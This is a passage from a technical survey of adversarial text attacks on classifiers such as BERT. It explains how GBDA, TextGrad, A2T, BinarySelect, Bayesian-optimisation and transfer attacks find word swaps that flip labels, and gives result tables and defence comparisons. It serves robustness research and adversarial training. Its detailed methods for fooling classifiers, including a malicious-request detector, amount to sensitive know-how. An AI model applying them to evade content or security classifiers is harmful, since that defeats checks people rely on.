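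Gradients carry information about which words matter. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a method for detecting adversarial texts, ranks words by the size of their gradients to find the ones an attacker has changed. This worked better than ranking them by attention (the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different words) or choosing them at random. But finding altered words is a different task from predicting which unaltered words to attack.

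More elaborate ways of ranking words may not work better than deletion when the attacker can see scores. *LimeAttack* (2023) replaced deletion ranking with LIME in a score-based attack on MR. The success rate was similar, but the attack changed more words.

### Fewer changes or fewer queries

Beam search produced the best texts and many of the successes. With embedding synonyms on Yelp, it changed 3.2% of the words, while gradient, deletion and unknown-token ranking changed 6.2% to 6.9%. In a 152-word review, beam search would change about 5 words and the other methods about 10. Perplexity rose by 20% with beam search, 38% with gradient ranking and 47% with deletion ranking.

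Against BERT, gradient ranking changed slightly fewer words than deletion ranking on all three datasets when the search space used embedding synonyms or WordNet, but slightly more on all three when it used HowNet. A developer who wants natural-looking examples would gain more from a slower search than from switching to gradient ranking.

### Ranking with fewer queries

An attacker without access to gradients has other ways to reduce the number of queries needed to rank words. Maheshwary and colleagues combine two scores for each word, one of which comes from a separate attention model that the attacker trains on another dataset. This model scores every word in a single pass, without querying the victim model.

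The second score estimates how much the best substitute would help. PWWS gets this by querying the victim with every substitute, but many of the resulting texts are almost the same, so this attack groups them by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar vectors the same code. A sentence encoder turns each altered text into a vector u. For each of five random directions r, the code gets a 1 if r·u is at least zero and a 0 otherwise. Texts with the same five-digit code go into one group, and the attack queries the victim with one text from each group. If 40 substitutes fall into 6 groups, ranking the word takes 6 queries instead of 40. The largest fall in the correct label's score becomes the word's second score, and the attack multiplies the two scores to rank the words.

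Maheshwary and colleagues gave their attack the same search space as each attack they compared it with. They report that it used 75% fewer queries on average, but the reduction depends heavily on which attack is the baseline. The figures below are for BERT on IMDB.

| Compared with | Its queries | New method | Its success | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,351 | 737 | 99.0% | 97.4% |
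| Genetic algorithm | 7,945 | 379 | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 1,584 | 563 | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| TextFooler | 1,130 | 750 | 98.8% | 98.4% |

TextFooler is the relevant comparison for anyone already using word ranking. The saving relative to TextFooler was about a third, but only 12% on the short sentence pairs of MNLI.

Ranking words with few or no queries can also lead to more queries later in the attack. In the PWWS search space on IMDB, attention alone ranked the words without any queries, but the complete attack used 851. Adding the hashing step, which does use queries, reduced the total to 563 because the attack reached the right words sooner. Random order used 508 queries but changed 13.3% of the words, compared with 7.5% for the full method, and succeeded less often.

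Other methods learn a ranking in advance or as they go. Explain2Attack trains a network to pick out important words using a dataset similar to the victim's. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, trained the network on the victim's own outputs instead. The average number of queries on IMDB fell from 403 to 346 against a convolutional network but rose from 440 to 653 against an LSTM. These averages don't include the queries used in training. Li and Yang fit a logistic regression to the successes and failures of earlier attempts, and its coefficients show which words tend to be worth attacking.

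Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, find influential words by binary search instead of testing every word. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the classifier's score more, and splits it again until one word remains. Finding the first word takes about 2 log₂ n queries for a text of n words, or 14 for 128 words. The attack stores the results, so later words take fewer new queries. On IMDB, finding ten words took 57 queries on average, while deleting each word in turn took 231.

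BinarySelect and deletion don't always pick the same words, because half of a passage can matter as a whole without containing the most important word. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the top word by deletion wasn't among BinarySelect's first ten. In a complete attack on Yelp, BinarySelect reduced queries by 32% but made the attack 5 points less effective. If the attack has to go through the entire text, BinarySelect needs nearly twice as many ranking queries as deletion, because it tests larger segments as well as individual words.

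In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) try to keep the savings without the losses. Hybrid Select divides the text into N parts and keeps splitting the most important one until it contains less than a tenth of the text, then tests the words in that part one by one. A variant makes the first split between sentences. Dynamic Select uses separate validation texts to learn which N works best for each range of text lengths. The table gives results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, with N = 3 for both hybrids.

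| Selection method | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 99% | 425 | 7% |
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 9% |
| Hybrid | 98% | 392 | 8% |
| Hybrid, split by sentence | 98% | 362 | 9% |
| Dynamic | 98% | 456 | 8% |
| Dynamic and hybrid combined | 99% | 395 | 8% |

Belde and colleagues report a reduction in queries of up to 25.82%, giving the drop from 484 to 362 as an example. This example compares the sentence-level hybrid with BinarySelect, which used more queries than deletion here because the attack could change any number of words. The hybrid used 15% fewer queries than deletion, but it also changed more words. Against some larger models, the reduction almost disappeared. On Llama 3, for instance, the word-level hybrid with N = 3 took 427 queries and deletion took 430.

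These methods provide only part of a gradient's benefit. In the Yelp experiment with embedding synonyms, ranking words by gradient removed all the ranking queries and hardly changed the success rate. Hybrid Select removes only some of those queries, and its approximate ranking can require more queries when the attack replaces words.

### A2T: using the gradient to train a model

Saving a few hundred forward passes matters in adversarial training, which needs thousands of new adversarial examples as the model changes, though it may not matter to a developer who tests a finished classifier once. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T ("Attacking to Training"), an attack designed for adversarial training that needs less computation.

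A2T takes its synonyms from the same kind of embedding table as TextFooler but ranks words by gradient. It also replaces TextFooler's sentence encoder with a version of DistilBERT that uses a tenth as much graphics memory. Yoo and Qi timed the two changes separately by attacking BERT with 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Seconds for 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 |
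| A2T | 5,988 |

Gradient ranking roughly halved the time, and the lighter encoder cut it by a further third. The first saving is surprisingly large, given that ranking accounted for only 19% of TextFooler's queries on IMDB in the original experiments. Yoo and Qi don't report success rates with these timings, so it's unclear whether the gradient version found as many adversarial examples.

Training starts with one ordinary pass through the data, followed by three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, A2T attacks the current model until it has adversarial examples equal to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on these along with the original texts. Because the examples are all generated at once, the attack's helper models and the training process don't have to fit in graphics memory together. The IMDB training set has 20,000 reviews, so each adversarial pass needs 4,000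 examples. At the speeds in the table, 4,000 attacks would take 6.7 hours with A2T and 19 hours with TextFooler. Failed attacks would add to both figures, because A2T skips them and tries other texts.

Yoo and Qi then attacked BERT again, using A2T and four attacks that were not used in the training. Each cell shows the success rate before and after adversarial training.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
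|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% / 12.7% | 20.9% / 13.2% | 25.4% / 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% / 66.0% | 91.6% / 90.6% | 55.9% / 57.9% |
| BAE | 60.5% / 46.7% | 52.6% / 51.5% | 37.8% / 34.4% |
| PWWS | 87.5% / 70.9% | 82.1% / 80.4% | 67.9% / 65.4% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% / 16.5% | 81.6% / 73.2% | 40.3% / 26.4% |

The training worked well against A2T and gave useful protection on IMDB. On MR it barely helped against TextFooler, BAE or PWWS, and on Yelp TextFooler succeeded slightly more often. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about the same or rose a little, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB.

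Yoo and Qi tested their adversarially trained model on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and it classified 94% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, it still succeeded on 66% of reviews. Old adversarial examples can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, so a developer has to rerun the attack after each round of training, which is more practical with a fast attack.

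Yoo and Qi also tested A2T-MLM, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Training on its examples reduced accuracy on ordinary text, probably because some of the substitutes changed the correct label. In *WADBERT* (2026), a detector of malicious web requests was less robust to A2T-MLM than to four query-based attacks. A2T-MLM needed 7 queries per request on one dataset and 57 on another, but the paper warns against comparing these counts with the budgets of attacks that don't use gradients. The attacks also differ in their substitutes and constraints, so A2T-MLM's greater success can't be attributed to its gradient ranking alone.

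## GBDA and TextGrad: optimising text with gradients

HotFlip and A2T use a gradient to choose or rank individual changes. GBDA and TextGrad take many small gradient steps, as projected gradient descent does on images, but they adjust probabilities rather than pixel values.

### How GBDA makes the choice of token continuous

Guo and colleagues designed GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, for transformers. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it keeps an n × V matrix Θ, with one number for each token that could stand at each position. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

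π_ij = exp(Θ_ij) / Σ_v exp(Θ_iv).

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a 43-token text needs 43 × 30,522 = 1,312,446 numbers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this is excessive, since most adversarial examples require changing only a few tokens.

At the start, the entry for the original token in each row is 12 or 15, and all the others are 0. A value of 15 gives each original token a probability of about 99%. A value of 12 gives it 84%, so a text sampled from the starting matrix would differ from a 43-token original in about seven places.

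GBDA looks for a matrix whose random texts fool the classifier. Drawing a token is all or nothing, so it has no useful derivative. The attack replaces the draw with a smooth version called the Gumbel-softmax:

π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T),

where each g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and T is a temperature. Adding this noise to a row and picking the largest entry would select each token with exactly its softmax probability. The formula softens that last step, so a small change in Θ produces a small change in the result.

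Suppose a row contains only "perfect", "spotless" and "flawless", with entries 2, 1 and 0, and the noise added to them is 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3. The sums are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3, so an ordinary draw would pick "spotless". With T = 1, the Gumbel-softmax gives the three words weights of 41%, 55% and 4%. With T = 0.1, the weight of "spotless" rises to 95%.

The victim model then receives a weighted average of the token embeddings, Σ_j π̃_ij e(j), at each position. With the embeddings from the earlier toy example, the average at T = 1 is (0.82, 0.59). No word has that embedding, but the network can still process it, and the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry of Θ.

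### Penalties for bad text

GBDA minimises the average of this sum over random samples:

margin loss + λ_lm × fluency penalty + λ_sim × similarity penalty.

The margin loss is max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0), where φ_k is the victim's raw score for class k, y is the correct class and κ is the margin by which a wrong class's score should exceed the correct one's. If the correct class scores 4, the highest-scoring wrong class scores 1 and κ is 5, the loss is 8. It reaches zero when a wrong class scores 5 points more than the correct class. The margin probably helps because the blends that the attack optimises differ slightly from the real texts it produces later.

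The fluency penalty is the negative log-probability of the blended text under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. The similarity penalty is 1 minus BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the altered text and averages these similarities, giving rarer tokens more weight. BERTScore compares the vectors that the language model produces for tokens in context, so a word's vector can differ between sentences.

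Both penalties have gradients, so GBDA can improve the text while it works towards a wrong label, whereas TextFooler can only discard candidates that fail a test. GBDA's drawback is that the language model and the victim must share a vocabulary, because both take the same blends as input. Guo and colleagues therefore had to train a new language model on BERT's tokens. When Hou and colleagues later ran GBDA's published code, they could use it against BERT but not against two other transformers, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

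Each GBDA run takes 100 steps, and each step averages the gradient over a batch of 10 samples. A run therefore makes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the victim model, equivalent to about 3,000 forward passes, plus many more through the language model. By comparison, TextFooler used 357 queries per article on AG News.

After the last step, GBDA draws up to 100 texts from the finished matrix, stopping when one fools the victim model. A text's tokens may change when it is converted to plain text and tokenized again. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, far below the 31.2% of altered words affected in CWBA, and rarely changed the outcome.

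### GBDA's results

Guo and colleagues used GBDA to attack BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset and compared the results with those for three query-based attacks. Each table cell gives accuracy after the attack, followed by encoder similarity.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | GBDA | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5%, 0.82 | 10.6%, 0.63 | 12.6%, 0.57 | 13.0%, 0.75 |
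| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7%, 0.92 | 5.1%, 0.77 | 6.6%, 0.74 | 12.0%, 0.90 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0%, 0.92 | 11.4%, 0.86 | 13.6%, 0.86 | 24.0%, 0.95 |

GBDA left the classifier with the lowest accuracy on all three datasets, and its texts were more similar to the originals than those of BERT-Attack or TextFooler. It also worked on GPT-2 and on XLM, a multilingual transformer whose accuracy on IMDB fell from 87.6% to 0.1%.

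However, GBDA had a much larger search space than TextFooler. It can put any of 30,522 tokens at any position, with no limit on the number of changes and no rule about parts of speech, while TextFooler considers at most 50 substitutes for each word.

Some of the published examples also show that a text can get a high similarity score even when its meaning has changed. In a news report about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, GBDA changed "Turkey" to "Barcelona" and "European Commission" to "eurozone Union". In an MNLI pair, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official values where these are available, and the second says that there is "no assigned value". After GBDA changed "no" to "varying", BERT's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment, and a reader's judgement might well change in the same way.

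The fluency penalty does improve the output. Without it, the report about Turkey contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

### TextGrad: choosing positions and substitutes together

Hou and colleagues built TextGrad to get similar benefits with less computation. Like BERT-Attack, it first uses a masked language model to list likely substitutes for each position. It allows changes only to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it removes antonyms and word fragments from the lists.

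TextGrad then uses two kinds of variable, all between 0 and 1. The variable z_i is the probability of changing position i, and u_ij is the probability of choosing candidate j if that position changes. The z values must sum to at most k, the number of changes allowed, and the u values at each position must sum to 1. With 50 candidates per position, a 43-token text needs 43 + 43 × 50 = 2,193 variables, while GBDA needs about 600 times as many.

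Each step works as follows:

1. TextGrad draws 20 altered texts using the current probabilities.
2. It runs each text forward and backward through the victim and averages the 20 gradients.
3. It moves z and u a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. It projects them back to values that satisfy the limits.

To project z, TextGrad clips each value to between 0 and 1. If the total still exceeds k, it subtracts the same amount from every value and clips again. Suppose k = 2 and a step produces 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 2.3. Subtracting 0.075 from each gives 0.825, 0.625, 0.525 and 0.025, which add up to 2.

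The victim therefore receives real tokens at every step, whereas GBDA gives it blends. TextGrad can still compute a gradient because the embedding at position i can be written as (1 − z_i) times the original embedding plus z_i times the substitute's. The derivative with respect to z_i is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings, which is HotFlip's estimate for that swap. HotFlip makes the swap with the best estimate, while TextGrad averages estimates from 20 different versions of the text and makes the promising swaps more likely without committing to any of them.

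The objective combines a fluency term with the margin loss, but sets κ to 0. The margin loss therefore becomes zero as soon as the label flips, leaving only fluency to improve. The fluency term sums how much less natural each substitute is than the word it replaces, as scored by the masked language model.

After 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 more texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity. If none succeeds, it starts again from different probabilities, up to 10 times. One run takes 400 forward and backward passes plus 20 final tests, or the equivalent of about 1,220 forward passes. The average number of restarts was 1.6 to 1.8, so a typical attack takes the equivalent of at least 2,000 forward passes.

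### The comparison on SST-2

Hou and colleagues let each attack on BERT change at most 25% of the words in a sentence, except GBDA, which has no such setting. The query-based attacks could use up to 2,000 queries. "Greedy" is a query-based attack that ranks words once and then tries substitutes from TextGrad's candidate lists, which HotFlip also used. BBA is based on Bayesian optimisation.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Perplexity | Seconds |
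|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | scores | 82.8% | 431 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | scores | 86.4% | 411 | 1.69 |
| BAE | scores | 86.6% | 287 | 1.15 |
| BBA | scores | 86.0% | 421 | 9.41 |
| Greedy | scores | 87.8% | 428 | not given |
| HotFlip | gradients | 56.1% | 278 | not given |
| GBDA | gradients | 85.7% | 314 | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | gradients | 93.5% | 266 | 3.65 |

TextGrad succeeded most often and had the lowest perplexity. Its perplexity is hard to compare with the others, though, because TextGrad uses GPT-2 to choose the most fluent of up to 20 successful texts, and Hou and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger model from the same family. The greedy attack makes no such selection. People judged that fewer than half of a sample of TextGrad's texts kept their original label.

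The greedy attack is the best baseline for judging what the gradient contributes. With the same candidates, TextGrad succeeded on 5.7 percentage points more sentences than the greedy attack, and HotFlip on 31.7 points fewer. Gradient-based attacks can therefore do much worse or somewhat better than query-based ones in much the same search space, depending on how they use the gradient.

Hou and colleagues also tested TextGrad with parts removed. The next table shows the success rates against BERT, including results on two more sentence-pair datasets, RTE and QNLI.

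| Dataset | Greedy | TextGrad | TextGrad without restarts | Without restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.8% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| MNLI | 88.2% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| RTE | 60.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| QNLI | 68.0% | 70.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| AG News | 60.4% | 74.5% | 68.9% | 54.2% |

TextGrad beat the greedy attack on four of the five datasets without restarts, but lost on all five without restarts or sampling. Most of its strength comes from testing real texts at every step rather than from the gradient alone.

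A more thorough query-based search might also close the gap. The greedy attack ranks words only once. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, retrying every position after each change sometimes gave a much higher success rate. Hou and colleagues did not test this kind of search, or beam search, on TextGrad's candidates.

At the strictest limit, where an attack could change only 5% of the words, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of SST-2 sentences and the greedy attack on 18.0%. In a 20-word sentence, that limit allows one swap. With 50 candidates per position, an attacker could test every possible swap with 1,000 queries, half the budget, and no gradient attack restricted to those swaps could succeed more often. TextGrad's lead at this limit is therefore evidence of an advantage over the greedy attack's word ranking, but not over query-based attacks in general.

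### The Bayesian-optimisation attack

Against BERT on AG News, the query-based attack BBA succeeded on 74.7% of articles with a perplexity of 147, while TextGrad succeeded on 74.5% with a perplexity of 303. These figures, from Hou and colleagues' own table, conflict with their claim that five steps of TextGrad are enough to beat the best query-based attack on every dataset. Against RoBERTa and ALBERT, TextGrad succeeded more often, by 9 and 30 percentage points, though BBA's perplexity was still lower.

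*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA), which needs only the victim model's scores. After each batch of queries, BBA fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested texts and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then queries texts with a high expected improvement over the best result so far.

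The model's predictions depend on how similar two texts are:

K(s, s') = σ² Π_i exp(−1[w_i ≠ w'_i] / β_i).

The indicator 1[w_i ≠ w'_i] is 1 if the texts have different words at position i and 0 otherwise, and σ² sets the overall scale. BBA learns a value β_i for each position. If β_i is 10, a different word at position i multiplies the similarity by 0.90, so the position hardly matters. If β_i is 0.5, the factor is 0.14. The attack therefore learns which words are important as it runs, instead of ranking them at the start.

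BBA can also explore more combinations of substitutes than a greedy attack. Lee and colleagues point out that a greedy attack with a fixed ranking considers only about as many texts as there are substitutes. With 20 words and 5 substitutes each, that is 101 texts, including the original. BBA can choose from all 3.7 × 10^15 combinations. Once it succeeds, it uses further queries to look for an adversarial example with fewer changes.

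Lee and colleagues gave BBA and TextFooler the same substitutes and attacked BERT. Each cell gives TextFooler's figure first.

| Dataset | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 89.2% / 95.7% | 115 / 67 | 20.0% / 16.9% |
| AG News | 84.7% / 96.0% | 346 / 154 | 24.9% / 18.9% |
| Yelp | 93.5% / 99.8% | 461 / 319 | 11.1% / 9.6% |
| IMDB | 99.1% / 99.6% | 712 / 339 | 8.6% / 6.1% |

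BBA did best on every measure in this table without using the victim's gradient, but it is slow. The computation needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of earlier results it uses. BBA limits this by working on one block of the text at a time and keeping only a varied sample of results, but it still took about nine times as long as TextFooler in the SST-2 comparison.

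That is a good trade for an outsider who pays for each query. It can also save time when the victim model is large and queries are slow. When Lee and colleagues attacked the large version of XLNet, a transformer, on Yelp, BBA was faster than the query-based attack PWWS.

### Running times in other experiments

Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes 20 seconds per example, which they describe as on par with BERT-Attack. In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, GBDA took nearly seven times as long as BERT-Attack and three times as long as TextGrad. The two comparisons may have used different texts. BERT-Attack took 16.0 seconds per review on IMDB in its original paper, and the sentences in SST-2 are much shorter.

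Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the same attacks again on BERT, using each attack's default settings and a newer graphics processor.

| Attack | Success on SST-2 | Seconds | Success on AG News | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 0.90 | 79.0% | 3.75 |
| BERT-Attack | 69.6% | 239.80 | 29.9% | 5.58 |
| BAE | 66.4% | 1.24 | 17.1% | 1.61 |
| GBDA | 83.4% | 9.32 | 42.1% | 13.86 |
| TextGrad | 94.0% | 19.94 | 85.9% | 7.98 |

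BERT-Attack's average of four minutes per sentence comes from a few extreme cases, as its standard deviation was almost half an hour. These cases probably occur when a word splits into several pieces and BERT-Attack has to rank many combinations. TextGrad's time on SST-2 also had a standard deviation larger than its average. Against RoBERTa, it took only 3.75 seconds. GBDA's time was steadier because it always runs its 100 steps, whereas a query-based attack can stop at its first success.

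TextGrad's advantage over TextFooler mostly disappeared at default settings. TextGrad succeeded slightly less often on SST-2 and QNLI, slightly more often on MNLI and RTE, and 7 points more often on AG News, and it took between 2 and 22 times as long. The limit on changed words probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, because TextFooler can normally change any number of words. When Hou and colleagues raised the limit from 25% to 30%, its success rate rose from 82.8% to 86.7%.

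TextFooler's texts also had higher encoder similarity than TextGrad's on all five datasets, for example 0.82 against 0.75 on SST-2. That comparison favours TextFooler because TextFooler uses the same encoder to filter its candidates.

GBDA's results changed even more. On AG News it succeeded 97% of the time in the original paper, 70% in Hou and colleagues' experiments and 42% in Abad Rocamora and colleagues'. The first and last both attacked the BERT model from the TextAttack library. The weight on the similarity penalty may account for much of the gap. Guo and colleagues tuned it between 20 and 200, while Hou and colleagues used 200 on AG News because lower values gave very poor text. Average encoder similarity was 0.82 in the original experiment and 0.93 in the one with 42% success. GBDA can be set to find more adversarial examples or to keep the text closer to the original, and the success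 rate alone does not show which was done.

### A defence that stops GBDA but not TextFooler

Hou and colleagues also attacked six defended versions of BERT. One defence, ASCC, trains the classifier to withstand harmful blends of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms. The table shows success rates on SST-2.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | BERT with ASCC |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 85.7% | 27.7% |
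| HotFlip | 56.1% | 61.6% |
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| BBA | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 92.0% |

Hou and colleagues do not explain why GBDA fell so far. A plausible reason is that GBDA computes its gradients on blended embeddings, the kind of input ASCC trains the classifier to resist. The loss may be flat or misleading on these blends even though real substitutions still fool the classifier. HotFlip and TextGrad compute their gradients on real tokens, and ASCC did not weaken either of them much. Another defence, PGD-AT, trains on embeddings altered in any direction instead of on blends of synonyms, and GBDA still succeeded against it 83.9% of the time.

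This would be a form of gradient masking, but the evidence is indirect. GBDA's penalties could also suit the ordinary model better, although its success rate against ASCC was low on RTE too, at 34.7%. Measuring the victim's loss on the blends along GBDA's path, and on the texts drawn from them, would help settle the question.

Testing a model only with GBDA can overstate its robustness. The ASCC model classifies 87.9% of unaltered sentences correctly. Its accuracy falls to about 64% under GBDA, but to 14.6% under TextFooler. For images, AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining gradient attacks with a query attack. Hou and colleagues suggest building a similar combination for text but did not try it.

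### Training with TextGrad

Gradient attacks might still be worth using if they produce better training data. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with examples that TextGrad generated during training, running TextGrad for 5 steps instead of 20. They trained another model with TextFooler for comparison. The table shows accuracy on unaltered sentences, under four attacks, and on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarial examples from several attacks.

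| Training | Unaltered | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | AdvGLUE | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 15.5% |
| With TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 54.9% | 32.2% |
| With TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 53.5% | 41.3% |

Training with TextGrad gave better average protection than training with TextFooler, but the TextGrad model misclassified almost one in five ordinary sentences. Each average includes the attack used in training. Without the TextGrad and TextFooler attacks, the averages are 40.7% for the TextGrad model and 31.8% for the TextFooler model, so the difference remains about 9 points.

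That difference may come from the substitutes rather than the gradients. TextGrad takes its substitutes from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack and BAE do, while TextFooler takes them from an embedding table. The model trained with TextGrad did best against BERT-Attack and BAE. Training on the greedy attack's examples would have separated the effects of the substitutes and the gradient search, but Hou and colleagues did not include that comparison.

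Their results support training on real altered text, as the HotFlip experiments did. Four defences that altered only the embeddings, including ASCC, averaged between 15% and 20% accuracy under attack.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the training with a variant that balances accuracy against robustness. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.2% to 71.4%, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92.4% to 80.9%. The model became no safer against single-character changes, whose success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.3%.

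### Later gradient attacks

GBDA and TextGrad only replace tokens. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses a special blank token to add insertions and deletions to a gradient attack.

In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present T-PGD, an attack that takes small steps directly in the embedding space. It feeds the altered embeddings through the first layers of a BERT model, then uses BERT's word-prediction layer to turn the result back into text. If the text has not changed, T-PGD continues from the altered embeddings instead of rounding back to the original words, so many small steps can add up to a new word. This avoids the problem in the toy example, where rounding kept undoing each step. T-PGD can take its gradients from a local model and needs only labels from the victim.

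Other studies have continued to adapt image methods. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) reports a higher success rate than BERT-Attack with fewer changes and queries. It also concludes that its attack needs less computation, but the lower query count supports this only if gradient passes are counted as queries. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which tests defended models with GBDA and three query-based attacks, gives no query count for GBDA.

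More recent work also uses gradient attacks, though often in limited roles. *Breaking BERT* (2025) uses one to push a tweet classifier towards a chosen wrong sentiment. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses GBDA's blended tokens, without the random noise, to measure how strongly two models respond to small changes in the token probabilities rather than to search for adversarial texts.

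In *WADBERT* and the study by Singh and colleagues, the gradient only ranked the words. In one news report in the Singh study, A2T changed "Space Tours" to "Space Visits" and "Outer space" to "Outside space". It also changed the day on which the US Senate passed a bill from Wednesday to Thursday. The study's genetic attack, which used only queries, changed two words in the same report, "Congress" to "Senate" and "final frontier" to "ultimate frontier".

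## Using gradients from a substitute model

An attacker without access to the victim model's weights can't run GBDA or TextGrad on it, but can use gradients from a substitute trained for the same task. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker sends one fixed text or keeps sending texts until the victim's label changes.

### Fixed texts carry over weakly

In the original experiments, TextFooler altered IMDB reviews until one classifier mislabelled them, and two other classifiers then labelled the same altered reviews. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

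| Reviews altered to fool | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |
| None (unaltered) | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.9% |

The LSTM was 85.1% accurate on the reviews that fooled BERT, less than 5 points below its usual accuracy. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% on unaltered pairs to 59.3% on texts that fooled ESIM, an LSTM-based model. The altered SNLI sentences average only eight words, so each swap changes more of the sentence and may be more likely to change the correct label.

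TextFooler probably transfers poorly because it stops at the first text that flips the label. That text lies just past the decision boundary of the model under attack, and another model's boundary may be a little further away.

Word swaps chosen using one model's gradients can also fail to fool another model. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, used HotFlip and TextFooler to attack an LSTM on short Yelp reviews, tuning both to cut its accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%. BERT, which scored 97.0% on the original reviews, still correctly labelled 91.7% of the reviews altered by HotFlip and 92.8% of those altered by TextFooler. Stronger settings cut the LSTM's accuracy to about 62% but lowered BERT's by only about one more point.

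### Which models make good substitutes

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured transfer among 63 classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. For each classifier, they took 500 texts that fooled it and counted how many also fooled each of the others. These are the averages on AG News for texts from PWWS, a query-based attack. The BERT family includes RoBERTa and ALBERT.

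| Texts made on | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled convolutional networks | Fooled the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| The BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial examples transfer best between similar models, and BERT-type models are much harder to fool with examples made on other types of model. To see which differences matter most, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and compared the transfer rate with that between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights. Changing the tokenisation (whether the model reads characters, subwords or words) lowered the rate by an average of 29 points. Changing the architecture lowered it by 20 points, the word embeddings by 9 and the number of layers by 7. The order was the same with a genetic attack, but the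 differences were only 1 to 3 points.

Attacking several local models at once, by averaging their outputs, produced texts that transferred better. Some changes fooled all 63 models, such as replacing "cut" with "contract" in a report on NASA's budget.

### GBDA: drawing samples until the label flips

GBDA optimises a matrix of token probabilities, from which the attacker can sample any number of texts. For the transfer version, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the victim's task and optimised the matrix against that model. They then sampled up to 1,000 texts and submitted them to BERT one at a time, stopping when the label changed, so the attack didn't need BERT's scores.

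A GPT-2 classifier is a convenient substitute because the ordinary GPT-2 language model has the same vocabulary and can be used to compute GBDA's fluency penalty. BERT can be the target despite its different vocabulary because the attack text is passed to it as plain text.

The table compares this attack with BERT-Attack, which does use scores. For MNLI, the attacks changed either the first or the second sentence of each pair.

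| Dataset | GBDA: accuracy after | Queries | Similarity | BERT-Attack: accuracy after | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 2.6% | 43 | 0.83 | 5.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 8.5% | 116 | 0.92 | 11.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| MNLI, second sentence | 2.3% | 37 | 0.75 | 7.9% | 19 | 0.55 |
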